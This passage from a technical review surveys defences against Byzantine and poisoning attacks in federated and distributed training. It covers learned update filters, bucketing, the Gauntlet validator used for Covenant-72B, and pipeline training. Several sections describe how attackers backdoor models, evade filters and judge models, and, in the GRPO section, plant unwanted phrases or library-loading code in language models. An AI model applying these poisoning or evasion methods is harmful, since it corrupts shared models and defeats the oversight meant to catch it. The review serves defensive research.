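An earlier method provides the best evidence on whether a trained filter can recognise new attacks. *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021) trains a network to weight updates instead of accepting or rejecting each one separately. The server starts with the coordinate-wise median as an estimate of the honest mean. Two small networks convert this estimate and each worker's update into shorter vectors, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is the update's score. Training pushes the score towards 1 for honest updates and −1 for false ones. The server then averages the updates with weights that rise steeply with the score, dropping updates whose weights are very low. It can repeat the process from the new estimate.

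Wan and Chen avoid RGCF's growing input by first representing the n updates in each layer of the model by their n principal components, the directions in which the updates vary most. But because their method starts from the median and compares workers with one another, it needs most workers to be honest, which RGCF does not.

One version of the classifier was trained on simulated backdoors, another on reversed updates and a third on both. Each was then tested against both attacks. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, in per cent. Lower backdoor success and higher accuracy are better.

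| Simulated attack | Backdoor success, 1 attacker | Backdoor success, 4 attackers | Accuracy under reversed updates, 1 attacker | Accuracy under reversed updates, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6.8 | 13.0 | 70.5 | 59.8 |
| Reversed updates | 8.7 | 34.2 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Both | 7.6 | 38.0 | 70.9 | 44.7 |

With one attacker, it hardly mattered which attack the network had trained on. With four, the network did worse against an attack it had not seen, but it still limited backdoor success to 34%, compared with 91% for plain averaging. The reversed updates here had the same length as honest ones, so the network could not have detected them by length alone.

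Training on both attacks gave the worst results when there were four attackers. Wan and Chen suggest that learning to detect one attack can cause false alarms under another, which makes the network less likely to reject updates. Adding every known attack to the simulation may therefore weaken a filter.

They also moved the backdoor's trigger, a pattern of red pixels, to other parts of the image. The defence still worked with one or two attackers but not with three or four. A single worker with an unusual update stands out, but when several workers' updates are unusual in the same way, the network can't distinguish an attack from workers that simply have similar images.

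*Enhancing Robustness in Federated Learning by Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Quan, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports better transfer between triggers. The server holds 5% of the training data and trains a detector on honest updates and on updates backdoored with a watermark trigger. In the test, the attackers instead used random patterns in the corners of the image. With 20 attackers among 100 workers, the detector scored a backdoored update higher than an honest one at least 96% of the time on each of three datasets. The backdoor then worked on 10% to 12% of images, close to chance.

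The attackers enlarged their updates by factors of 10 to 100, which could have made them easy to detect by length alone. But Quan and colleagues note that a poisoned update can have a length below 1 before enlargement, while honest updates range up to about 20. Some poisoned updates may therefore have had a normal length at a factor of 10, yet detection was about as good as at 100. This suggests that the detector learned to use more than length. However, it examines only one layer of the model, and both triggers are small changes to an image, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a different kind of attack.

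### Smaller inputs and stronger simulated attacks

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the filter's input to two numbers. The server gives every worker the same few clean images, and each worker must include 100 copies of them in its training data. An honest worker's model should classify these images with high confidence, and a poisoned model with less. The server compares each model's confidence with a reference model's, once over all classes and once for the correct class alone. It then uses a support vector machine, trained on 100 simulated honest and malicious models, to accept or reject the model.

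FedGuard solves several of RGCF's problems. Its input doesn't grow with the model, the server measures confidence itself, and the clean dataset is tiny. For MNIST, the dataset has about seven images, too few to include all ten digits, so training on it alone is not a serious alternative. With i.i.d. data and 27 of 30 workers Byzantine, FedGuard reached 96.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.6% for plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust reached only 26.2%, but its root dataset was just as small.

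Jiang and colleagues tested the filter against seven attacks at once, but they trained it on known attacks and held none back to check whether it transfers to new ones. One of the seven is named after *A Little Is Enough*, but its attackers add Gaussian noise to their parameters instead of a shared shift, so the small coordinated shift remains untested. Byzantine workers also receive the seven clean images. A worker could train its model to be confident on those images but perform badly on others, which would defeat the premise of the test.

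Other methods train against more capable attackers. In *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024), the server uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward, to learn how to combine updates. The method stayed accurate on four datasets against attacks designed to look statistically normal, including one that imitates honest workers. *Sibai* (Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2025) uses a Siamese network, which learns to compare pairs of examples and can work with few of them. Götz et al. report that it detected backdoors even when attackers adapted to the defence, and had a higher F1 score than eight recent methods.

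A filter can also keep learning after the simulation ends. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023) describes a defence that first trains against simulated attacks and then adapts during real training, using rewards from its encounters with attacks that may not have been simulated. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) adds simulated attackers that learn by reinforcement, and reports strong results against poisoning and backdoor attacks of unknown type. Continued learning reduces the need to predict every attack in advance, but the server needs a reward that reflects the harm, and ordinary accuracy would not reveal a backdoor.

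## When honest workers hold different data

Most of the filters described so far rely on honest workers drawing their data from the same distribution, which they seldom do in federated learning. Hospitals treat different patients and phone owners write in different languages, so an honest worker's gradient can differ from the others' in the same direction every round. Such a worker looks to the server much like an attacker that consistently shifts its gradients in one direction.

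### Two worlds with the same messages

Suppose ten workers each report the value of a single parameter that best fits their own data. Nine report 0 and one reports 10. The right answer is 1, the mean of all ten, if the tenth worker is honest, and 0 if it is dishonest. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so it cannot tell which case it is in. An answer of 0 or 1 may be wrong by 1, while an answer of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

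More rounds don't help, because the tenth worker can report 10 every time whether it is honest or not. In the running example, we can learn over many rounds which ten of the 50 workers add a shift of length 100, but not whether they are sending false gradients or have unusual data. The correct mean differs by 20 between these two cases, so any rule will be off by at least 10 in at least one of them.

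Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) turned this argument into a theorem in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They measure heterogeneity by ζ², an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the mean of the honest workers' true gradients. It excludes sampling noise, so larger batches don't reduce it. They prove that for any algorithm there are n loss functions, at least (1 − ε)n of them belonging to honest workers, for which the mean honest gradient at the algorithm's output has an expected squared length of at least a constant times εζ².

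In the proof, a fraction ε of the workers disagree with the rest by ζ/√ε, which is about as much as ζ² allows. If these workers are honest, they move the mean by ζ√ε, and the halfway answer is off by half of that, so the squared error is εζ²/4. In the example with ten workers, ε is 0.1 and ζ² is 10, so the bound is 0.25, the square of 0.5. The losses in the proof are parabolas without noise, so neither more computation nor a better-behaved loss would remove the error.

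### Losing honest data without an attack

Robust rules can fail when honest workers hold different data, even if nobody attacks. If 11 workers send +1 and 10 send −1, the mean is about 0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the median with plain averaging on MNIST, using about 20 workers, none of them Byzantine. Each digit had roughly half as many examples as the one before, and most workers held a single digit. The median reached 80% accuracy and plain averaging reached 99%. Because the three most common digits made up about 88% of the examples, a model trained with the median could score 80% after learning only two or three digits.

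An attack called mimic exploits the differences between honest workers' data. All the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much weight. To choose a target, the attacker finds the direction in which honest messages vary most, then picks the worker farthest along it. A filter can't reject the copies for their content without also rejecting the original.

### Bucketing

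In bucketing, the server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of k, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example with 21 workers, enough groups of two usually contain both +1 and −1 to make the median of the averages 0.

Averaging messages in groups of k divides the expected squared distance between honest messages by k. But one false message contaminates its whole group, so the Byzantine share can rise from ε to kε. When k is 2, five false messages among 25 can contaminate five of 13 groups, or 38%. The theorem therefore requires kε to stay below one half for the median and the geometric median, and below one quarter for Krum.

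The table gives test accuracy in per cent with k = 2. Data were sorted by digit in all tests. The mimic tests used equal numbers of each digit and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
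| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Krum still performed poorly under the mimic attack, but the theorem covers Krum with groups of two only if fewer than an eighth of the workers are Byzantine. Centred clipping hardly needed bucketing. It starts from a guess at the mean, shortens each message's difference from that guess to at most a set radius, and averages the results. It discards no messages, but the operator has to choose the radius.

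Karimireddy and colleagues also found that the original analysis of Krum does not account for the fact that the choice of message depends on the data. Zeno's proof contains the same kind of mistake.

Bucketing doesn't identify the honest workers. If nine workers send 0 and one sends 10, averaging them in groups of two gives four 0s and one 5, and the median is still 0. If the tenth worker is honest, its data is lost just as before. The server also can't determine which worker in a suspicious group to exclude.

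### The error that remains

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a suitable robust rule, combined with worker momentum, reduces the squared gradient norm to order εζ². This matches their lower bound up to a constant, so further training can't improve the guarantee.

In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate this permanent error from the part that vanishes with training. They describe a robust rule by a number, here called κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is at most κ times the honest messages' average squared distance from that mean. The permanent error, measured as the length of the gradient, is at least of order ζ√κ.

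When one worker in five is Byzantine, no rule can have a κ below 0.33. Shi and colleagues list values of 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the median and 8 for Krum. Karimireddy and colleagues' bound applies to the best possible rule. Shi and colleagues' newer bound applies to the worst rule with a given κ, so it shows how much a poor rule can add to the unavoidable error.

Shi and colleagues also bound the number of gradients needed to make the rest of the error small. The part caused by noise is proportional to κ + 1/((1 − ε)n). Adding workers shrinks only the second term. With 50 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and the lowest possible κ, the sum is 0.36, about 14 times the 0.025 for a plain average of the 40 honest workers.

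For non-convex losses, their own methods match these bounds up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, the guarantees also contain powers of the condition number, the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves tight bounds on the permanent error for simpler methods, with and without momentum.

### Information that breaks the tie

Overlapping data can rule out one of the two worlds. Suppose f of the n workers are Byzantine. The data has 2f-redundancy if any n − 2f honest workers would arrive at the same model as all the honest workers together. According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), an algorithm can find the exact minimum of the honest workers' total loss if and only if this property holds. In the example, 2f-redundancy implies that the tenth worker is lying, because if that worker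 were honest, eight of the others would give 0 and all ten would give 1.

*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) explains that workers with the same data distribution satisfy the condition trivially, but workers with different data can satisfy it too. Suppose ten workers each know a different point on one straight line, and the model is the line's slope and intercept. Any two honest points determine the line, so the condition holds with up to four Byzantine workers. If four Byzantine workers report points on another line, that line crosses the true one at most once, so it fits at most five of the ten reported points, while the true line fits at least six.

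When the data is noisy, no line fits all the points exactly. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes an approximate form of redundancy, which guarantees an answer close to the minimum but not necessarily the exact minimum.

**A limit on how far honest workers differ** also helps. If the server knows that no honest worker is more than 3 from the honest mean, the report of 10 must be false, because if it were honest, it would be 9 from that mean. But a Byzantine worker can report 3.3 instead. The server can't rule out that this report is honest, so an unavoidable error of about 0.17 remains.

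The error can disappear if honest workers agree more closely as training proceeds. This happens when a model has enough parameters to fit all their data at once, since every honest gradient is then zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to the exact optimum if honest gradients typically differ from their mean by at most B times the mean's length, for a small enough B. With one worker in five Byzantine, their constants for the geometric median with bucketing allow a difference of only about 7% of that length. This limit is severe for workers that hold different digits, although B fell in the researchers' experiments as the network grew.

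*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives a limit of 1/(B² + 2) on the Byzantine fraction that any method can tolerate under a similar assumption. The limit is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2.

**A representative trusted sample** addresses the question directly. If a tenth of the honest data resemble the tenth worker's, a random sample of 44 examples has a 99% chance of including at least one like them. Zeno's tests on disjoint data used a sample drawn from the whole dataset. A sample that left out the tenth worker's kind of data would only give the server more reason to reject that worker's gradients.

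*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted data to filter updates in fair federated learning, where workers for whom the model performs poorly gain influence by multiplying their updates by their loss. An honest update may therefore have a large norm. The server computes one reference gradient per class from 20 trusted examples of that class, then approximates each update as a sum of these references with no negative coefficients. It discards updates whose coefficients add up to far more than the median total, and then those that the sums approximate worst.

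An honest worker that holds only a rare class can pass the filter because its gradient still resembles one of the references. With ten honest and four Byzantine workers in each round, FUSE reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst of seven attacks, compared with 44% for FLTrust, the next best method. FUSE's theory assumes that workers differ only in their class proportions, so that one worker's images of cats resemble another's.

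### False data in place of false gradients

Verifying each worker's calculation doesn't distinguish an attacker from an honest worker with unusual data, because an attacker can compute a harmful gradient correctly from false data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove this for personalised federated learning, where each user has their own model and a penalty pulls it towards a shared one. One user can move the shared model to a chosen target with false gradients if and only if they can move it as close to that target as they like with a false dataset.

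The proof first replaces the false gradients with a false model. If the gradients settle down to a fixed vector, some fixed model would produce almost the same vector. The attacker then labels many inputs with that model's answers and follows the training rules from there. The result depends on four conditions:

- Every user's loss is convex.
- The step size is constant.
- The false gradients converge.
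- A user who supplies enough consistent data always recovers the model behind those data, whatever the other users send.

Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition, but deep networks generally don't, because different parameters can represent the same function. The theory can still apply if users train only the last layer and the attacker can create an input with any internal representation it needs.

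Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with a target model that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. One attacker with 2,000 fabricated examples succeeded against ten honest users with 6,000 real examples each. The gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty grew with the distance between models rather than the square of that distance, a change that limits the length of each user's gradient.

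The equivalence also extends impossibility results to false data. No method can guarantee an error below ε/(1 − ε) times the largest disagreement between honest workers. For the ten numbers, this bound is a ninth of 10, or about 1.1. It exceeds the earlier 0.5 because the guarantee has to scale with honest disagreement. If the tenth worker is lying, the other nine agree perfectly, so the method must return 0. But if one of those nine is lying, the honest mean is 10/9. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so the method still returns 0 and its error is 10/9.

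The theorem covers only where an attacker can move the shared model, and the two attacks differ in other ways. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* finds that Byzantine failures hurt generalisation (performance on new data) more than data poisoning does.

### The Spectral Sentinel threshold

Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, proposes a limit on detection that depends on σ²f², where σ² is the variance of honest gradients in each coordinate and f is the Byzantine fraction. Mishra states that a method using only gradients can detect Byzantine workers when σ²f² is below 0.25, and that no such method can do so reliably at or above 0.25.

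The proof is three sentences long and doesn't derive the number 0.25. Its first assertion is that above the threshold, Byzantine gradients can match the mean and variance of honest ones. But Byzantine workers can do this at any σ and f by drawing from the honest distribution. The second assertion is that below the threshold, an attack that evades detection must violate the limit on variance.

The two worlds contradict that second assertion. If nine workers report 0 and one reports 0.01, the variance is 0.000009 and σ²f² is about one ten-millionth. The server still can't determine whether the tenth worker is honest.

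The threshold also has no meaning without a normalisation. If the operator multiplies the loss by 10 and divides the step size by 10, ordinary gradient descent takes exactly the same steps, but σ² becomes 100 times as large. A system's σ²f² could rise from 0.01 to 1, taking detection from possible to supposedly impossible, although the only change in the messages is that each is ten times as long. Dividing σ by the gradient's length would remove this problem, but the threshold would then have to be derived again. If σ happens to equal 1, the threshold is f = 1/2, the familiar majority limit. Mishra also defines f in some places as a number of workers, which would give another threshold.

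The experiments don't support the threshold either. Detection rates were between 96% and 98% for Byzantine fractions from 10% to 49%, but σ²f² never exceeded 0.056. The listed values imply a σ² of at most 0.44, too low for any Byzantine minority to reach the threshold. A graph shows detection falling from 97% to 45% at σ²f² = 0.25, far outside the range of those tests. Mishra also reports 82.5% detection beyond the threshold when the system adds privacy noise. A server could add such noise to the messages itself, so this result, if correct, contradicts the claim that detection is impossible there.

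The detector also assumes that honest gradients from different data have the same spectrum of eigenvalues as pure noise. This assumption rests on the Marchenko-Pastur law, which requires entries drawn independently from one distribution. But two groups of honest workers with different data can produce a large eigenvalue, just as a shared false shift does.

### Which honest workers the server discards

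In fair federated learning, high losses make workers' messages longer, so a filter that screens messages by length may discard those from the workers for whom the model performs worst. Sun and colleagues report that FUSE, which uses trusted examples, rejected at most 9.7% of the messages from honest workers with high losses.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, studied the same problem in more than 54,000 training runs on hospital data. On heart disease data from four hospitals, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping reduced the influence of the Swiss hospital, which had 6% of the training data. But on breast cancer and skin lesion data, larger institutions tended to lose influence. The rules discounted whichever hospital's updates were most unusual, regardless of its size.

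Weighting hospitals by their number of examples creates a different risk, that one large contributor can control the result. One centre held 53% of the skin images, so the weighted median returned that centre's message and failed when that centre attacked.

Malkani also repeated each run without the attacking hospital, to separate the harm done by its false messages from the harm of losing its honest data. When the largest hospital attacked, losing its data reduced performance under the unweighted rules by 15 to 19 percentage points on the heart data and 7.5 to 10.4 on the skin data. The false messages changed performance by at most 2.6 points on the heart data and reduced it by 2.3 to 3.8 on the skin data. Wrongly discarding an honest hospital of that size could therefore do more harm than an attack that the rule has contained.

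Bucketing can't help with only four hospitals. They form just two buckets of two, and if one hospital is Byzantine, the server can't tell which bucket contains it.

In some applications, an unusual worker may not be mistaken. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of moderating hate speech, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive. They argue that discarding outliers there can amount to ignoring the views of minorities.

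## Gauntlet and Covenant-72B: scoring strangers' updates to a language model

Heterogeneous data is much less of a problem when workers train a language model on public text. The organiser can assign each worker a random part of the same dataset, so updates from honest workers differ mainly by sampling noise. The organiser can also test the updates on other parts of the dataset.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system for training language models. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware can register as a worker without approval or identification. In each round, the workers send compressed pseudo-gradients. A participant called a validator tests some of them, chooses which to combine and determines how much each worker earns.

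Gauntlet's validator measures how much a worker's update helps the model, rather than checking whether the worker followed the prescribed calculation. Lidin and colleagues want workers to improve on that calculation, for example by processing more text in each round, and an exact check would reject such improvements.

### The loss score and the rating

The loss score is Zeno's score without the penalty on length, so it measures only how far an update lowers the loss:

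L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here L is the loss, θ the current parameters, Δ the pseudo-gradient and D a random sample of the training text. The step size β is usually smaller than the learning rate used in training, because one worker's update is noisier than the average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that scores were negative more often and the workers' ranking became inconsistent with larger steps.

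In the algorithm Lidin and colleagues list, the validator also replaces each coordinate of the update with its sign, because training does the same to the combined update. An update multiplied by 1,000 has the same signs and therefore the same score. They write that badly scaled updates will often score poorly, but this test can't detect an update that is merely too large.

A worker's loss score varies widely from round to round, even if the worker does nothing differently, so comparing raw scores from different rounds would be misleading. The ranking within a round is more reliable, and workers that processed more data tended to rank higher, but the validator has time to test only a few workers each round. It treats each round as a match between those workers and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. It can then use the ratings to compare workers it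 has never tested in the same round.

### Catching copied and duplicate updates

Workers upload their pseudo-gradients to storage that everyone can read, so a worker could skip the computation by copying another's update and submitting it before the round closes. Someone could also register several times and submit the same update under each name. The loss score can't reveal either trick, because the copied update still lowers the loss.

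To catch copied updates, Gauntlet assigns each worker its own text to train on in every round. The validator computes the loss score twice, once on this assigned text and once on random text. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on it more than on other text, so an honest worker's update should score higher on its assigned text than on random text. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it should score higher on the copier's assigned text only about half the time.

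The validator keeps a running average μ of these comparisons, counting +1 when the assigned text has the higher score and −1 when the random text does. If an honest worker's update does better on its assigned text in 70% of tests, μ settles around 0.4, while for a copier it settles around 0. A worker's overall score is μ times its rating, so a copier's score stays near zero even if the copied updates are excellent.

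Someone with two registrations could probably pass this test twice with the same update by training it on the text assigned to both. Gauntlet discourages multiple registrations by paying each worker in proportion to the square of its margin over the lowest score. A worker 2 points above the lowest score earns as much as four workers 1 point above it combined. But this helps only if the duplicate updates score lower than an update from a single registration would.

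### Cheap checks and the top 15

Loss tests take a lot of computation, so the validator uses simpler checks on a larger group of workers. A worker fails if it

- sends its update outside a short time window, or not at all,
- uses the wrong format, such as an array with the wrong dimensions, or
- has fallen out of step with the shared model.

For the last check, each worker sends two parameter values from every array in the model. The validator averages their absolute differences from its own values and divides by the learning rate. Each round moves a parameter up or down by one learning rate, so the result roughly indicates how many rounds the worker is behind. The limit is 3. But moves in opposite directions cancel, so if the directions were random, a worker 14 rounds behind would score 2.9 on average and often pass.

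Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to about 24% of its previous value. The validator always checks the highest-ranked workers, so it can quickly replace one that stops working properly.

In the first large run, each update used only the contributions of the 15 workers with the highest overall scores, weighted equally. Like Krum, this rule discards many honest messages.

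Before averaging, the system scales the chosen updates to the same length so that none can dominate. Lidin and colleagues don't expect honest updates to vary much in length, because they assume that the workers' data are i.i.d. They report that the scaling greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine workers, but they give no figures. They also report that it did not affect convergence in simulations where every worker cooperated.

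### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, for 20,000 rounds. The validators could test five workers per round. The standard script processed about 400,000 tokens per worker in each round, but workers were free to process more.

The table gives percentage accuracy on three sets of test questions. AdamW is a standard optimiser, used here for centralised training with the equivalent of 15 workers. DeMo is the compression method that Templar-1B's workers used, and its figures come from an earlier paper that used different training data.

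| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

Templar-1B matched the AdamW model after the same number of steps, but it may have used much more text. Its loss fell faster in the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that the payments led workers to process more data or tune their settings. If the workers processed 200 billion tokens, Templar-1B used two-thirds more text than the AdamW model to reach the same accuracy.

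They also simulated three workers. One followed the standard script, one processed twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The loss scores fluctuated widely, but the ratings soon ranked the worker with more data first and the outdated one last. The simulation shows that the ratings can distinguish useful work and one kind of fault, but it doesn't test them against an attack, because none of the workers was malicious.

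### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with a model 60 times as large, with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each worker needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors and took 30 local steps before sending a pseudo-gradient. The token count is an estimate because workers send only pseudo-gradients and can change how much text they process, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by the developer, Covenant AI.

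To send updates over ordinary internet connections, workers transmitted only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. Two honest workers may therefore send quite different sets of coordinates, which would make it harder for a distance filter to compare them, a problem that Gauntlet's loss test avoids.

The validator chose up to 20 updates per round, and the system then scaled them relative to their median length. If the system shortens an update from 1,000 times the median length to the median length, that update can move the average of 20 updates by at most a twentieth of the median length.

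The next table compares the finished model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, both trained in conventional data centres. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Covenant-72B (1.1 trillion tokens) | LLaMA-2-70B (2 trillion) | K2 (1.4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
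| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |

Covenant-72B averages 69.6% over the seven tests, compared with 71.3% for LLaMA-2-70B and 69.3% for K2. That is a good result for a model trained on little more than half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B. But its lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, came from a short final phase of training on higher-quality data, which raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

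In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark calls the run "a meaningful win" for distributed training but says it is far from the frontier. The 20 or so workers had about 160 processors in total, while frontier developers train on tens to hundreds of thousands.

### What the run shows about filtering

The run shows that a large model can learn well from strangers' updates when a validator selects them in this way. Any false updates that got through did not push accuracy far below that of comparable models. The validator also kept enough honest updates for training to succeed.

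Nobody knows which workers, if any, were Byzantine, so it is impossible to calculate how many false updates the validator caught or how many honest ones it wrongly rejected. There was also no second run without Gauntlet, so plain averaging might have worked equally well if nobody attacked. Useful work earned tokens, so the payments may have prevented attacks that the filter would have missed.

No rejection rate has been published, but an average of 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model, so about 31% of submissions went unused. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons, but don't say how common each was. Much of the gap comes from the limit of 20 contributors per round, which would have excluded at least 4.4 updates on average even if every update had passed. The checks can therefore have reduced the number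 of contributors by at most 3.1 per round on average.

Neither paper reports a controlled attack, in which researchers submit known false updates and count how many the validator accepts. Experiments with Zeno and SafeguardSGD included such attacks on small models. A similar test of Gauntlet would provide more evidence about its filtering than another successful public run.

### Harm that gets through

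In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues concede that a worker may do harm that the scores don't detect, such as planting a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged. They also concede that a worker may send one very bad update before the validator can downgrade it.

The second problem has already occurred. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an educational page about the system, describes how someone disrupted the entire training network on Christmas Day by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing it and then strengthened the defences. Scaling updates to a common length largely prevents this attack, even if the validator never recognises the sender as malicious.

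A worker can still send a harmful update of normal length. Learn Bittensor reports that the 1.2-billion-parameter run used about 200 processors. If each was a separate worker, the validator tested each worker's loss only about once every 40 rounds, or roughly once an hour. A worker with a good rating could send harmful updates in between, as long as they passed the fast checks. Learn Bittensor describes a milder form of this problem, in which workers earn a high score and then switch off their machines. The fast checks can soon catch a missing update, but detecting a harmful one requires a loss test.

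### Trust in the validator

Anyone can be a worker, but the workers have to trust the validator. Bittensor has several validators, which put tokens at risk as a guarantee of honest work, and a consensus procedure combines their scores. For simplicity, however, only the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of top workers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. If it were malicious, it could select only its accomplices' updates or distribute an altered model.

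Even an honest validator can disrupt training. Covenant AI reports that validators became unstable during the 72-billion-parameter run, for example by running out of memory, which could put workers out of sync with the shared model. Covenant AI left the Bittensor network in April 2026.

In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), more of the screening happens before a machine joins, when a central service verifies its software. In a 40-day public run, 330 contributors' machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run. Each worker holds only some of the model's layers, so none can run Gauntlet's loss test alone. The software check also can't rule out that a machine's hardware will later return wrong results.

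### When the messages are text

Developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to each question, and a program rewards those with the right format and final answer. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Many workers can generate the answers together, exchanging only the text. Each worker computes its own update, so a malicious worker can't send a false gradient, but it can still send a harmful answer.

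Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that such answers can teach honest workers' models unwanted behaviour. The program checks only the format and the final answer, but a high reward reinforces the whole answer, including any harmful content. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with one malicious worker among four. Without a defence, an irrelevant phrase from the malicious worker appeared in almost all the honest models' answers within 40 training rounds.

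Blagoev and colleagues reject the closest equivalent of a distance filter, which would be to discard answers with unusual rewards, because the few good answers early in training may be outliers. If one answer in a group of 12 is correct, its reward is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and it is the answer the model most needs to learn from.

Two other filters were tested. The first rejects an answer if any word or word fragment in it is not among the 50 most probable at that point according to the worker's own copy of the model. The second uses a separate language model to judge whether the answer is correct and free of malicious content, and sets the reward to zero if it isn't.

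| Unwanted content | Probability filter | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | stopped | stopped |
| Code that loads an outside library | stopped | stopped |
| False arithmetic | missed | stopped after about 50 rounds |
| Needlessly long reasoning | missed | missed |

The probability filter misses false arithmetic because a wrong digit can still be among the 50 most probable continuations, and it misses overlong answers because the model itself generated them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task, since neither filter can distinguish a malicious long answer from an honest one.

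The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted only 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the irrelevant phrase. But in a separate test, it rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest solutions. Such a false positive gives a correct answer the same reward as a wrong one, so training can push the model away from the correct answer instead of just losing an example.

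A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. The smaller judge did much worse when it had to decide without first writing out its reasoning, accepting 86% of the answers with the phrase.

Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers that adapt to the filters, and they warn that text written to manipulate the judge could get past it. They suggest a stricter version of the probability filter for workers with identical models. If the workers' calculations were exactly reproducible and their random seeds public, any worker could check whether an answer matched what the model would have produced. The filter could then reject every altered answer, even one made entirely of probable words.

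## Sentinel: outlier tests on messages between layers of a model

A worker in Gauntlet needs enough memory for the whole model, because its update covers every parameter. Pipeline training, the method Agora uses, removes this requirement by giving each worker only a few of the model's layers. Workers then have to exchange intermediate results as well as gradients, and the filters described so far can't check those results.

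### How pipeline training works

The organiser divides the model's layers, in order, into stages. Several workers, called replicas, hold copies of each stage. A batch of text enters at the first stage. Each worker applies its layers and passes the activations to a worker at the next stage, and the last stage calculates the loss. The calculation then runs backwards, and each worker receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its activations, uses it to compute the gradients of its parameters, and passes a gradient back to the previous stage. In the 8.6-billion-parameter run that Avraham and colleagues describe, machines called trainers relayed all these messages between stages.

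The replicas of a stage can still combine their parameter gradients with a robust rule such as Krum. Their activations can't be averaged because each replica processes different text. One false gradient among eight has an eighth of the weight in their average, but a false activation replaces the correct one for its batch. Every later stage then calculates from it, and the errors flow back through all the stages. The first message that looks abnormal may therefore come from an honest worker at a later stage. A false gradient sent during the backward pass affects only earlier stages.

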